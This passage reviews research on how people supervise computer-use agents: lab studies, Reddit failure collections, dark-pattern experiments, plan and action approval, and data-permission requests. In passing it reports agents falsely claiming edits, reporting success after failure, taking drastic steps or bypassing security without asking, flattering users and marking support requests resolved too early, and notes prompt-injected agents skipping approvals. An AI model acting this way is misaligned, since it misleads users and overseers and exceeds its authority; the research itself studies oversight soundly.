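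They also disagreed about how much of the work they should do themselves. Some were happy to let the agent choose the outline and design, while others wanted a say in every slide. The same slides could therefore please one person because the agent had saved her the work and disappoint another because it had done the part he wanted to do himself.

### What people want to see and control

Cheng and colleagues at Apple reviewed nine agents, watching demonstration videos where these existed and spending half an hour with each agent they could install. After discussing their findings with eight designers, engineers and researchers, they grouped 21 design questions into four areas: how users give commands, how agents explain their activity, how users control agents, and what users believe about the agents.

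The researchers then had 20 participants use the agent, which a researcher was secretly playing. Half booked a holiday home and half shopped online. Each session included a run that went well and an ambiguous request, such as a trip to Springfield when several towns have that name. In one faulty run, the agent got stuck in a loop looking for an unavailable option. In another, it finished smoothly but got a detail wrong, such as the dates. The risky runs involved making a payment and contacting another person.

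All 21 questions came up in the sessions, and no new ones did. The researchers take this as support for their map, but the support is weak because they designed the tasks around the map and used its categories to label what participants said.

Participants wanted to see the agent's actions on the screen. Following its pointer gave them a sense of control and reassured them that it was doing what they had asked. Yet they generally agreed that they wouldn't watch closely in everyday life, because the agent would then save them little time or energy. One pointed out that a stop button isn't enough if nobody is looking at the screen. Those who planned to do something else while the agent worked wanted to know how far it had got, how long it would take and whether anything had gone wrong.

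Participants wanted to be able to interrupt the agent with a new instruction, or take over briefly and then hand the task back. They also wanted to undo a single mistake without losing the rest of the work. Some wanted limits on what the agent could access. One didn't want it ever to open a health app, and another didn't want it to switch on the microphone without asking.

Participants wanted more involvement when the stakes were higher. They insisted that the agent get their permission before doing anything irreversible. One was happy to let the agent log in and add a payment method if it stopped just before the final click. Another thought people would soon let it pay for a pizza but would hesitate over large purchases. Participants also wanted to confirm before the agent started a voice call with customer support.

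Factors other than stakes also shaped what people expected of the agent. One participant wanted it to go step by step when registering a bus card, a low-risk task, because the website would be unfamiliar. People with a precise goal expected the agent to carry it out and come back at the end. People who were still exploring wanted suggestions and were more forgiving of errors, but some were less willing to let the agent resolve an ambiguity itself. If it picked one of two similar products without telling them, they might never learn that the other existed.

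The participants were only describing what they would like. They all worked at the company that ran the study and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have wanted to please their colleagues. They also had no real booking to lose, and someone who insists on approving every payment in the laboratory may grow less careful after a hundred have gone through without a problem.

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) report findings from the same study again in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, so the evidence in both papers about what users want comes from one group of 20 people. They describe the same eight practitioners, 20 participants and 612 coded quotes, and they state that this part comes from their earlier work. They count eleven agents instead of nine, apparently because they count two versions each of UI-TARS and AutoGLM. The new material is about a tool for designing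 prototypes of agents, which they developed after a study with 12 people and tried out with 14 others.

### What users report outside the laboratory

People who use agents for their own purposes run into problems that a short session on a chosen website can't show. Zhang and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about agents that operate screens, read 1,850 of them and kept 221 that described unwanted results. They then interviewed 14 users, whose tasks included ordering food, booking tickets and sending messages.

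They sort the failures by the stage at which they arise:

- **Understanding the request.** One agent took the name of a drinks brand, Yidiandian, literally as "a little bit". Another, told to create a spreadsheet, made a questionnaire.
- **Acting on the screen.** Agents missed small buttons and ones that appeared for only a few seconds. One ordered two items without notifying the user.
- **Producing the result.** A user asked for flights on the 19th and 26th, and the agent selected the 18th and 27th. It also invented email addresses.
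- **Responding to trouble.** Agents got stuck in pop-up windows, repeated the same clicks and took so long that some people would rather have done the job themselves.

Users put considerable effort into working around these problems. Some learned to write very exact instructions. An agent that couldn't carry out "open VPN" (a program for private internet connections) could succeed if the user named the program and the button to click. One user drew grid lines over a picture of the screen to help the agent aim, but it still often got only one of the two coordinates right. People solved the "prove you are human" tests on ticket websites themselves. They also supervised runs, restricted what the agent could access, or ran it on an isolated system, where a mistake could do less damage.

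The study shows the variety of failures but not how often they happen, and some of its examples are fears rather than failures that happened, such as that an agent might delete all of a user's files. Others may be second-hand, because they closely match mishaps that Anthropic described when it launched its computer-use feature in October 2024. In one, an agent left "our coding demo" to look at pictures of Yellowstone, and in another, an agent accidentally stopped a screen recording.

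Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find reports of delegation failures, cases where an agent handles a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. The model found 6,623 reports in 4,367 posts. When the researchers compared its labels with their own on 95 posts, about 95% of the failures it flagged were real, but it missed about a third of those present.

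They divide the reports into 23 categories in seven groups:

| What went wrong | Share of reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time, cost and when to stop | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| False accounts | 17.3% | It reports an edit it never made |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | It takes a drastic step without asking |
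| Manner towards the user | 6.8% | It agrees with the user against the evidence |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | It marks support requests as resolved too early |

About three quarters of the posts with failures come from three communities centred on coding tools, so the percentages don't describe people who use agents to shop or book travel. The researchers also excluded cases in which an agent lacked the ability to do something, so many of the missed buttons in Zhang and colleagues' study would probably not count. Still, agents that keep running without making progress appear in both collections and in the laboratory, and that agreement across very different sources is better evidence than any of the percentages.

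The workaround in the title is to supervise the agent constantly. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, babysits most of the agent's actions, which takes several times longer than doing the job by hand. Another spent a long time reviewing a plan because the agent kept proposing unnecessary parts, including a new email service when one already existed. Both users caught problems, but supervising the agent used up the time it was supposed to save.

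### The failures people don't mention

Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the results suggest that unprompted complaints miss many problems. The survey first asked each person to describe a time when an agent had failed to meet expectations. Only 36 described a specific failure of delegation, and the answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. Each person then read short scenarios for five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. For every category, at least one person had. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, but nobody in the survey had mentioned it unprompted.

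How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many survey participants had experienced it (the rank correlation was 0.03, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match). The survey figures are also imprecise, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and some may have read a vivid scenario and counted a vaguely similar event as the same thing.

Participants thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. More of them tended to have experienced the kinds of failure they considered easy to notice. Flattery is visible in the reply, whereas an agent can switch off a security control without the user seeing it. Only 5 of 17 people reported an agent bypassing security, and only 1 of 14 reported exposed information. These failures may be rare, or people may not have noticed them, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

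Interviews and think-aloud sessions have the same problem. They record the disappointments that people notice, which are often about speed, manner and taste. Fixing all of these would make agents more pleasant to use, but the errors that users miss would remain.

### Whether people want more transparency

Much goes wrong out of sight, and participants asked to see more, but they also complained about having too much to read. Sometimes the same person did both. The woman who regretted not stepping in when an agent was going in circles also described "an almost overwhelming amount of information".

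In Shome and colleagues' study, some participants wanted only the final result and others wanted regular updates. Both groups found the agents' records hard to read because important moments were mixed in with routine ones and shown in the same format. Of the two products, Manus wrote a detailed log of every action, whereas Operator was more concise but tended to freeze without explanation. A shorter log would have helped Manus's users find the important moments, but Operator's users needed a message that it was stuck.

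The two complaints differ in whether the information would change what the user does next. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants did not want to read that the agent was clicking the only button on a page, but did want to know its reasoning whenever it had to make a decision. A user can't act on a list of forty successful clicks, but she can correct the agent if she learns that it has chosen one of several towns called Springfield, stop it if it is about to pay, or help it if it is stuck.

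How an agent shows its activity also matters. Participants who praised visibility often meant watching the pointer move on the page, which they could follow at a glance. Complaints about volume were mostly about text, and a log that fills the screen gets in the way. People wanted to be able to look even if they seldom would, so a live view may be worth having even if users rarely open it.

Both research teams discuss progressive disclosure as a remedy, in which the agent shows a few important points and the user can open the details. This would deal with the excess text, but if the agent picks the points, it can flag only the problems it recognises, and agents often report success after they have failed. The user would then get a short, readable account that omits the error. Showing everything isn't a solution either, because long traces are hard to check.

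Neither team tested whether people caught more errors when given more or less information. Their results show what people find useful or tiresome, which isn't always what would protect them from the agent's mistakes. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study said that by watching the agent scroll through a list of holiday homes, they would see that it had looked at only six. A summary naming the best home might omit this, and a reader who hadn't seen the list would have no reason to ask about it.

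## Watching an agent while it works

In the second phase of their dark-patterns study, Tang and colleagues tested whether people avoid a website's tricks more often when supervising an agent than when doing the task themselves. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised eight recorded Operator runs. They approved by letting the video play and refused by skipping the task.

People did escape more often when supervising. It is much less clear that their supervision was the reason.

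### Sixteen tricks

Each task took place on a mock shopping, social media or video website with a single dark pattern. In the "bad default" task, the participant subscribed to a content creator's store, and the form had a pre-ticked box agreeing to share her data for personalised advertising. She could avoid the pattern by unticking the box. The "trick question" was a similar box with a label that began "Do not leave this box unchecked if you would not like to avoid consenting". The safe choice was again to untick it, but she first had to work out what the label meant.

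In the "forced registration" task, the participant wanted to comment under a video, but a pop-up blocked her until she created an account. The "hidden information" website placed a clause about sharing personal data deep inside a scrolling box of terms and conditions. In both tasks, she could avoid the pattern only by giving up.

The table shows how often participants avoided each pattern. The last column shows what Operator did in the first phase of the study, when nobody was supervising it.

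| What the website did | Person alone | Person supervising | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked a consent box in advance (bad default) | 33.3% | 80.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Worded a consent box confusingly (trick question) | 45.5% | 81.8% | Stopped to ask |
| Made data sharing a condition of subscribing (forced disclosure) | 25.0% | 50.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Buried a data-sharing clause (hidden information) | 20.0% | 33.3% | Stopped to ask |
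| Demanded an account (forced registration) | 40.0% | 25.0% | Stopped to ask |
| Slipped an extra product into the basket | 70.0% | 100% | Avoided |
| Disguised adverts as search results | 70.0% | 91.7% | Avoided |
| Used emotional language about a product | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Kept asking for the user's location | 83.3% | 100% | Avoided |
| Made the premium plan stand out | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
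| Claimed that few items were left | 90.9% | 100% | Avoided |
| Claimed that many people had bought the product | 100% | 90.9% | Avoided |

The other four patterns were a countdown timer, a crowded settings menu, a needlessly long cancellation process and a button that made users feel guilty for cancelling. Everyone avoided these, whether they were working alone or supervising, and so did Operator.

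The paper's text says that participants were less likely to fall for dark patterns when they supervised an agent in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows this for only ten. The avoidance rate was unchanged at 100% in four others and lower in two, so supervisors did no worse in 14 tasks. The project page of Tang and colleagues gives the same rates. Tran, in *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a news article from Northeastern University, reports that people fell for the patterns even more often when they supervised, but that happened with only two of the patterns.

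Each percentage comes from ten to twelve people, so single rows can mislead. For example, the fall from 40% to 25% for forced registration is a change from 4 people in 10 to 3 in 12. Across all patterns, the percentages imply that participants fell for the pattern in 49 of 176 tasks when working alone (28%) and 28 of 176 when supervising (16%). Twelve of the patterns had different rates in the two conditions, and ten of those rates were lower with supervision. If supervision made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This estimate is rough because the same people contributed to every row, but the improvement is probably real.

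The rate for people working alone also looks believable. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a test of web agents against dark patterns, included 200 human participants who were not told about the patterns. The patterns worked on them in 31.0% of the tasks in one set and 33.4% in the other.

### Whose success it was

In the first phase, Tang and colleagues gave the same websites to six agents without supervision. Operator avoided eleven of the patterns and stopped to ask the user for confirmation on the other five. The other agents did worse. The researchers connected four general-purpose models to a browser through a tool called Browser Use, and all four accepted the pre-ticked consent box. The box came up in the reasoning of two of them, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, but they left it ticked.

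The researchers chose Operator for the second phase because it was the best of the six, and they didn't want supervision to consist of correcting an obviously weak agent. But Operator was so careful that supervisors had few mistakes to catch, and perhaps none.

It helps to split the supervised results by what Operator had done on its own:

| Operator by itself | Patterns | Failures, person alone | Failures, person supervising |
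|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the pattern | 11 | 12 of 121 | 2 of 121 |
| Stopped to ask | 5 | 37 of 55 | 26 of 55 |

If the recordings showed Operator behaving as it had in the first phase, a participant who let the video play without looking at the screen would have scored 100% on the first eleven patterns. Ten of the 21 failures that supervision seems to have prevented belong to this group, so Operator's own behavior would explain why they were avoided. One of the two remaining failures may have come from overruling the agent, since the researchers list among the reasons for failure a participant who disagreed with its choice and then relied on a claim of popularity.

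On the other five patterns, Operator handed the decision to the participant. Participants did better than they had alone, but they still let the agent go ahead in 26 of 55 cases. If nobody had answered its questions, Operator would have given away no data, but it would have left five tasks unfinished.

People also avoided patterns differently in the two conditions. A person working alone avoided the pre-ticked box by noticing and unticking it. A supervisor was watching a recording, so she couldn't untick anything, but she could skip the task. Skipping counted as avoidance whether she objected to the box or just felt uneasy that the agent hadn't scrolled through the terms. Tang and colleagues found that participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, and so avoided patterns they had never identified.

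This seems to have mattered. For the two consent boxes, which someone working alone could escape by unticking, avoidance rose from 9 of 23 cases (39%) among people working alone to 17 of 21 (81%) among people supervising an agent. The other three patterns (forced disclosure, hidden information and forced registration) could be avoided only by skipping, with or without an agent. Avoidance of these was 9 of 32 (28%) alone and 12 of 34 (35%) under supervision. Supervision therefore made little visible difference where both groups had the same means of escape, though with groups this small the contrast with the consent boxes could be partly chance.

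Giving up rather than registering isn't always the better choice, either. The paper's list of criteria describes the registration as optional, but its appendix describes a pop-up that blocks access until the user has an account. One participant found the request normal, since some websites require an account to post. Someone who wants to leave a comment and knowingly creates an account has made a reasonable trade, but the study counts her as manipulated.

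The reasons participants gave are consistent with the numbers. Among people working alone, the researchers recorded 22 instances in which someone succeeded because they recognised that the provider meant to deceive them. The corresponding list for supervision has no such entry. It has 20 instances in which the agent's choice matched what the participant wanted, and 17 in which the participant hadn't noticed the pattern because of the pace or the limited view. People working alone weren't always alert either. Their most common reason for success, with 47 instances, was a personal preference such as a favourite brand or a nicer product picture. All these figures count remarks in interviews, so they don't show what share of successes each reason explains.

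This matters because most agents appear to be less resistant than Operator. *DECEPTICON* found that dark patterns succeeded against agents in more than 70% of runs, over twice the rate for people, and that they worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. Even for Operator, there is only one result per website, and a second run might have gone differently. If an agent falls for most tricks, a supervisor who lets the video play will end up accepting its mistakes. Most readers of a study of supervision probably want to know how many of those mistakes people would catch, which can't be measured with an agent that made none.

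### Seeing only what the agent looks at

The video page had two panels, one with the agent's plan in text and the other with its actions on the website. Most participants looked back and forth between them, though some relied on the plan alone. Participants stepped in when something surprised them and otherwise tended to accept what the agent did without much thought. When the agent asked for confirmation, as it did before placing an order, they almost always checked.

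Tang and colleagues argue that supervising the agent had a drawback that the avoidance rates don't reflect, which they call attentional tunnelling. Participants followed the agent's path and stopped paying attention to the rest of the page. Four people said they had looked only at the product the agent selected and so missed emotional language or claims of scarcity attached to other products. Two more had inspected only the browser tab that the agent opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

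Another participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags. When he went back to the website afterwards, he noticed that the bags might be smaller than he wanted and said he wouldn't have chosen them. He had never compared the products, which he would probably have done if he had done the shopping himself. The agent hadn't broken any instruction, and he hadn't fallen for a dark pattern.

These accounts are good evidence that some people's attention narrows while they supervise. The researchers go further and conclude that supervision reduced people's awareness of dark patterns. For their main figure, they explained deceptive design to participants after each task and asked whether they had seen any. Participants answered "no" in 66% of cases when supervising the agent and 59% when working alone.

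That difference is too small to support the conclusion. The gap is 7 percentage points, with 176 answers in each condition. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% interval from about −3 to +17, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Comparing each participant's answers across conditions might narrow the interval. Participants also rated the websites as less deceptive and less covert when supervising, which fits the researchers' view, but these ratings are not independent confirmation because they come from the same people after the same tasks.

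Even a reliable gap would have more than one possible explanation. Operator may have avoided some tricks, which would leave the supervisor less to notice. If it never opened the product with the misleading claim, a participant who reported seeing no manipulation may have described the recording accurately. Her awareness would be lower because the agent avoided the trick, not because she failed to pay attention.

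The participants watched recordings, which show only the parts of the page that the agent scrolled to. They could pause, continue or skip, but they couldn't take over and scroll back up to look at the cheaper bags, as someone supervising a live agent could. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from the video rather than from supervision. The researchers could have tested this by showing another group recordings of a person doing the same tasks. If those viewers missed as much, the agent wouldn't be the cause.

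Recordings only partly explain this. A live view also shows only the screen the agent is using, and users have to interrupt the run to see anything else. The bin-bag problem would arise in a live view too for anyone who didn't think to interrupt.

### Guessing at reasons

Eight participants described switching between the agent's text in one panel and its actions in the other, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. While a user reads that the agent intends to subscribe, the agent may already have moved past the consent box.

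Even participants who kept up often couldn't tell why the agent had done something. Thirteen of the 22 said they had to infer its intentions. One asked why it had bought a particular product and guessed that it was the cheapest. If he was wrong, he had talked himself into accepting the purchase. People who have to guess an agent's reasons will tend to assume they are good.

Tang and colleagues think this guessing also used up attention that participants could have spent on the website. That is plausible, but they didn't measure mental effort or compare the interface with one that displayed the agent's reasons. But more explanation might not help. One participant complained about facing a long article of the agent's thoughts and wanted the agent to highlight the important terms on the page. Another wanted the agent to offer its top three choices, let her decide and then ask her to confirm.

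The researchers similarly propose marking on the page itself which sections the agent has read, which options it has considered and which suspicious features it has found, so that the user doesn't have to look back and forth. A note that the agent had compared two of twenty bin bag products would have shown the participant what he was missing. But an agent can't highlight a pre-ticked box it has overlooked, so the marks might draw the user's attention away from that box. Nobody in this study tried the design.

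### Whether people keep watching

Participants in a supervised session have little to do except watch, whereas a user at home can open another tab. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what people do during short waits, from about 15 seconds to several minutes, while an agent works. Their participants used agents that write code, research a subject or generate images and video, not agents that operate a screen, but the problem of what to do while waiting is much the same.

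They first interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used such agents several times a day. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions, and eleven said they switched to other work, so most of them did both at different times. Watching sometimes helped, as when one person saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. More often, participants couldn't make sense of the record scrolling past. One participant without a technical background couldn't evaluate the agent's work at all and said, "I basically trust it." Another reported missing the end of runs even while watching for it.

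Leaving the agent to work alone was also difficult, because nobody could predict how long a run would take. One participant said it might be five seconds or an hour. People who turned to something else had to keep checking whether the agent had finished, got stuck or needed an answer, so they gave neither task their full attention.

In a second study, 16 people worked with agents for about 15 minutes per task, half of them generating video clips and half building small web applications. The researchers asked them to spend the waits as they normally would. Half of the waits lasted longer than 76 seconds. With the ordinary interface, participants spent 35% of the waiting time on other browser tabs and left the agent's tab at least once in 26 of 56 waits. They answered messages, looked at lunch menus and shopped for a gift.

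The 35% figure misses some inattention. It leaves out time in programs outside the browser, which the logs counted separately, and time spent looking at a phone, which they couldn't detect. One participant left the agent on the screen while using his phone so that he could glance up at it, and the logs showed him on the agent's tab the whole time. The participants also knew that researchers were recording their screens, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

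The figure may still be too high for computer-use agents, because a live view of a browser gives people something to watch. Participants switched away much more when generating video, where the page showed little besides a spinning symbol, than when building applications, where they could watch the code grow. But these waits were mostly a minute or two, and an agent may work for far longer on a task that takes a skilled person an hour or more. Cheng and colleagues' participants liked seeing the pointer move but said they wouldn't watch closely in everyday life.

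Pu and colleagues also tested Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's, meant to keep people involved. It lists decisions the agent has made that the user never specified, suggests ideas to explore and answers questions about the run, but it can't change the agent's work. Each participant did one task with it and one without. With Sidecar, time on other tabs fell to 13%, and participants left the agent's tab in only 7 of 63 waits. Six people discovered decisions they didn't want while the agent was still working. One intervened when he realised halfway through that the agent was building a different game from the one he had in mind. In his task without Sidecar, he hadn't understood what the agent was making until he saw the finished screen.

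Staying at the screen took effort for participants. Their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and some could not keep up with the suggestions. Five said the tool's novelty had contributed to their interest, so the effect might fade after a few weeks.

The study also contained no planted errors, so it can't show whether people who stayed caught a larger share of the errors. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. They were following a list that another model had picked out instead of the agent's path, and they could miss a bad decision that wasn't on the list just as easily as the man watching Operator missed the other bin bags.

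Tang and colleagues studied people who were present for the whole run. Most of those participants supervised by reacting to the first sign of unexpected behaviour, which users can't do while they are away. Users who leave for part of a run depend on the agent to call them back, and then have to answer its question without having seen the steps that led to it.

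## Approving plans and single actions

An agent can ask for approval before the run, at every action, or only at actions that look risky. In the museum example, a user who reviews the plan sees the whole task at once and can add a missing step, such as comparing prices. But the agent hasn't opened the site yet, so the plan can't mention the donation box the site ticked in advance. Approving every action doesn't necessarily help with the box either, because leaving it ticked takes no action. The agent clicks the date, the ticket and the payment button, and the user can approve all three clicks without reading about a donation. She has a chance to catch it only if the payment request lists what she is paying for.

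Approvals also take time. Zhou, MacLellan and colleagues (2025) treat when an agent should ask for approval as a scheduling problem. If the agent asks only at the end, one early error can force a complete restart, while asking at every step is tedious. In a preparatory study, eight participants repeated a cycle of confirming, diagnosing an error, correcting it and having the work redone.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong. A check takes the user 10 seconds and always finds the error, and the agent then redoes everything from the faulty step up to the check, at 20 seconds a step. Checks and repeated work together take an average of 8.5 minutes if the user checks every step, 3.8 minutes if they check only at the end, and 1.7 minutes if they check after every ten steps. But the agent can't unsend an email, and a payment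 may be hard to get back, so the user has to check those steps before the agent takes them.

Some products therefore ask for human input only at selected moments. Microsoft describes a computer-use agent that contacts a person named in its settings when it needs confirmation or more information. Magentic-UI, the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets users edit the agent's plan and approve consequential actions.

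An agent that asks for approval only at important moments spares the user most requests, but it has to recognise those moments. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, which draws on 400 web sessions with more than 4,200 human and agent actions, describes agents that often pass critical decision points without asking or request unnecessary confirmation. Prompt injection makes this harder, since a compromised agent may not detect anything that needs approval.

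### Four strategies on live websites

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent, with 48 participants working in a live web environment. The researchers describe each strategy by its delegation structure (roughly, how the person and the agent divide decisions) and its engagement level (how much the person takes part). Approving a plan and then letting the agent run is a different structure from deciding on each action as it comes up, and either can demand more or less of the user's attention.

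Problematic actions were less common with strategies built around a plan, but these strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions to the same degree. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy affected how many problems people faced more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them.

A plan might reduce problems because the user notices a bad step and removes it, or because the agent strays less when it has a list to follow. The difference in problem rates fits both explanations. If the second accounts for most of the difference, a plan would help even when nobody reads it carefully, and designers shouldn't count the user's approval as a safeguard.

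Participants didn't consistently rate one strategy above the others. Their trust ratings differed most clearly between contexts, so people may trust the same strategy more in one setting than in another.

The qualitative results help explain why people failed to step in. Participants had the means to intervene, but they also had to realise, while the agent was still working, that their judgement was needed. People may still decide badly when an agent asks them directly. Tang and colleagues' participants often let Operator go ahead on the kinds of website where it stops to ask.

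### Why stopping rates can mislead

A problem does harm only if it occurs and nobody stops it. The harm rate is therefore

$$\text{Harm rate} = P(\text{problem occurs}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{user stops it} \mid \text{problem occurs})\bigr),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that". A strategy can lower the harm rate by preventing problems, by helping people stop them, or both.

In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, the agent asks the user to approve each action, and problems occur in 40 runs. Half of the problems are obvious, such as signing the user up for a membership, and half are subtle, such as a wrong date. The user stops 80% of the obvious problems and 20% of the subtle ones. If she also reviews the plan beforehand, she removes 15 of the obvious problems, because the plan mentions them, but none of the subtle ones. She is as alert during the run as she was without the plan review.

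| In 100 runs | Action approval only | Plan review and action approval |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious problems that occur | 20 | 5 |
| Subtle problems that occur | 20 | 20 |
| Obvious problems she stops | 16 | 4 |
| Subtle problems she stops | 4 | 4 |
| Stopping rate | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Harm rate | 20% | 17% |

Plan review has reduced harm, even though the share of problems the user stops has fallen from 50% to 32%. The share fell because plan review removed the problems she was good at stopping and left mostly hard ones, not because she became worse at stopping any of them.

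The stopping rate can also fall because a user who has approved the plan feels that she has done her checking and really does pay less attention afterwards. If she stopped only 4 of the 25 remaining problems, the harm rate would be 0.25 × 0.84 = 21%, slightly worse than without the plan review. A researcher can't tell from the stopping rate alone which of these has happened.

In Chen and colleagues' study, problems occurred more often under some strategies than others, so each strategy's stopping rate covers a different set of cases. The results therefore don't rule out that planning makes people better at stopping a given problem. To test this, researchers would have to present the same problems under every strategy, for instance by planting them in pages that the agent reaches after the user has approved the plan.

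A strategy that prevents many problems leaves fewer cases for calculating a stopping rate. In the invented example, the difference between 50% of 40 cases and 32% of 25 cases is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points, so the drop could be due to chance. The harm rate counts every run, so its set of cases doesn't change with the strategy.

### Who notices a flawed plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to isolating what the user contributes, because everyone's agent had a plan but only some people could edit it. The 248 participants, recruited through Prolific, were each assigned to one of four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or change its actions, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Each participant went through six everyday tasks in random order.

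The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a now very old OpenAI model, and called functions in a simulated environment instead of operating live screens. To set an alarm, for example, the agent called a function named "create_alarm", and the participant saw a card with the function's name and details. The participant could let the agent proceed, give feedback in words, or choose another action and fill in its details. Such a card is probably easier to check than a click at some point on a web page.

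Three of the starting plans had flaws. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and also sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction unless someone split the step in two. The table shows how often each group got the correct result:

| Task | Starting plan | Neither | Approve actions | Edit plan | Both |
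|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, user involvement made no reliable difference to the results, but it helped in some tasks and hurt in others. Editing fixed a few currency exchanges but introduced errors in some of the alarm tasks, where the original plan was already correct. Across all tasks, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added steps only 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have cut details that the agent needed.

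Approving actions helped most in the trip task, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request and a careful user could correct it. Yet more than three quarters of the trips were still wrong when users approved the actions. In the currency task, people who could only approve actions couldn't succeed. Even if they noticed the missing transaction, they couldn't add it, because the plan was fixed once execution began.

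Contrary to what He and colleagues had expected, involving users did not make their trust better calibrated. Before execution, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted that the plan could give a correct outcome. The published averages imply that, among the 127 people who couldn't edit the plans, about 13% distrusted a given plan whether it was good or flawed, so their answers didn't help separate good plans from bad. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

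The participants' judgement may have been somewhat better than these results suggest. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as mistaken whenever the plan scored less than full marks for quality, but the question they asked participants was about the outcome. When nobody intervened, the flawed credit card plan led to the correct outcome 78% of the time, while the good travel plan did so only 6% of the time. Someone who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the travel plan would probably have been right about both outcomes, yet the study counts both answers as mistakes.

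Participants' judgements after execution avoid this problem, because the researchers compared them with the actual result. After the researchers excluded tasks where editing had made the plan worse, 64% to 66% of these judgements were correct in every group. People who had approved each action were no better at telling whether the task had succeeded than people who had watched it run automatically.

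Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could intervene in the actions did so at least once. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and correct result. Being involved made the work more demanding and left them less confident. Editing plans raised their ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

These results make it less likely that the benefit Chen and colleagues saw came mainly from users fixing plans, although the two studies used different agents and tasks. A current agent would probably write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so users would have fewer flaws to find but also more good plans that they could make worse.

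### Giving away data an agent doesn't need

Agents also need permission to use personal information. A plan to book a flight may not mention that the airline's form requires a passport number. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people answer such permission requests. They recruited 205 people in the United States, removed two for invalid responses, and had the rest train an imaginary personal assistant on a website.

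The participants went through 20 scenarios in areas such as travel, shopping and finance. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "share but ask next time", "refuse but ask next time" or "never share". In five scenarios, the assistant also requested data it didn't need. The researchers had already asked participants about their privacy concerns to make them more cautious, and every scenario carried a warning that the agent or its tools might collect too much.

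Still, 97.0% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once, and only 18.7% decided appropriately on at least 90% of the data types they saw. They were more careful with information that sounded sensitive. They withheld a social security number about 46% of the time when the task required it, but usually shared a workspace name, an obscure label from office software, when the task didn't require it.

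In another part of the study, participants selected the data they thought a task required. They shared an item about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly thought it wasn't. Confusion about the task therefore doesn't explain all of the oversharing. The scenarios used no real data, so participants lost nothing by sharing it, and they may share less when the data is their own.

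Wu and colleagues report that participants became more cautious when the assistant asked for too much. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, while the share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Only five scenarios contained unnecessary requests, so participants had fewer chances to choose either option. This makes the fall weak evidence of caution and the rise more convincing.

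The researchers' system aims to spare users most of these requests by predicting their answers. It combines a language model, which learns from a person's earlier decisions, with a method that uses the decisions of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those in which it had high confidence. Accuracy was 66.9% without a record of a person's earlier decisions, but answers to one to four requests raised it by 10.8 percentage points.

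However, a system that accurately predicts people's answers doesn't necessarily protect them, because it also copies their mistakes. If a user tends to share her workspace name with tools that don't need it, the system will share it for her. This would save her the trouble of answering, but she would no longer see the requests that might have made her reconsider.

### Less approving, more interrupting

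Experiments are too short for habits to form, so records of everyday use are useful. The largest set comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which mostly works with files and commands rather than a screen. Users can approve its actions one at a time or let it approve them automatically.

In figures Anthropic published in February 2026, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%, according to *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article on the data. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to Anthropic's text as reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

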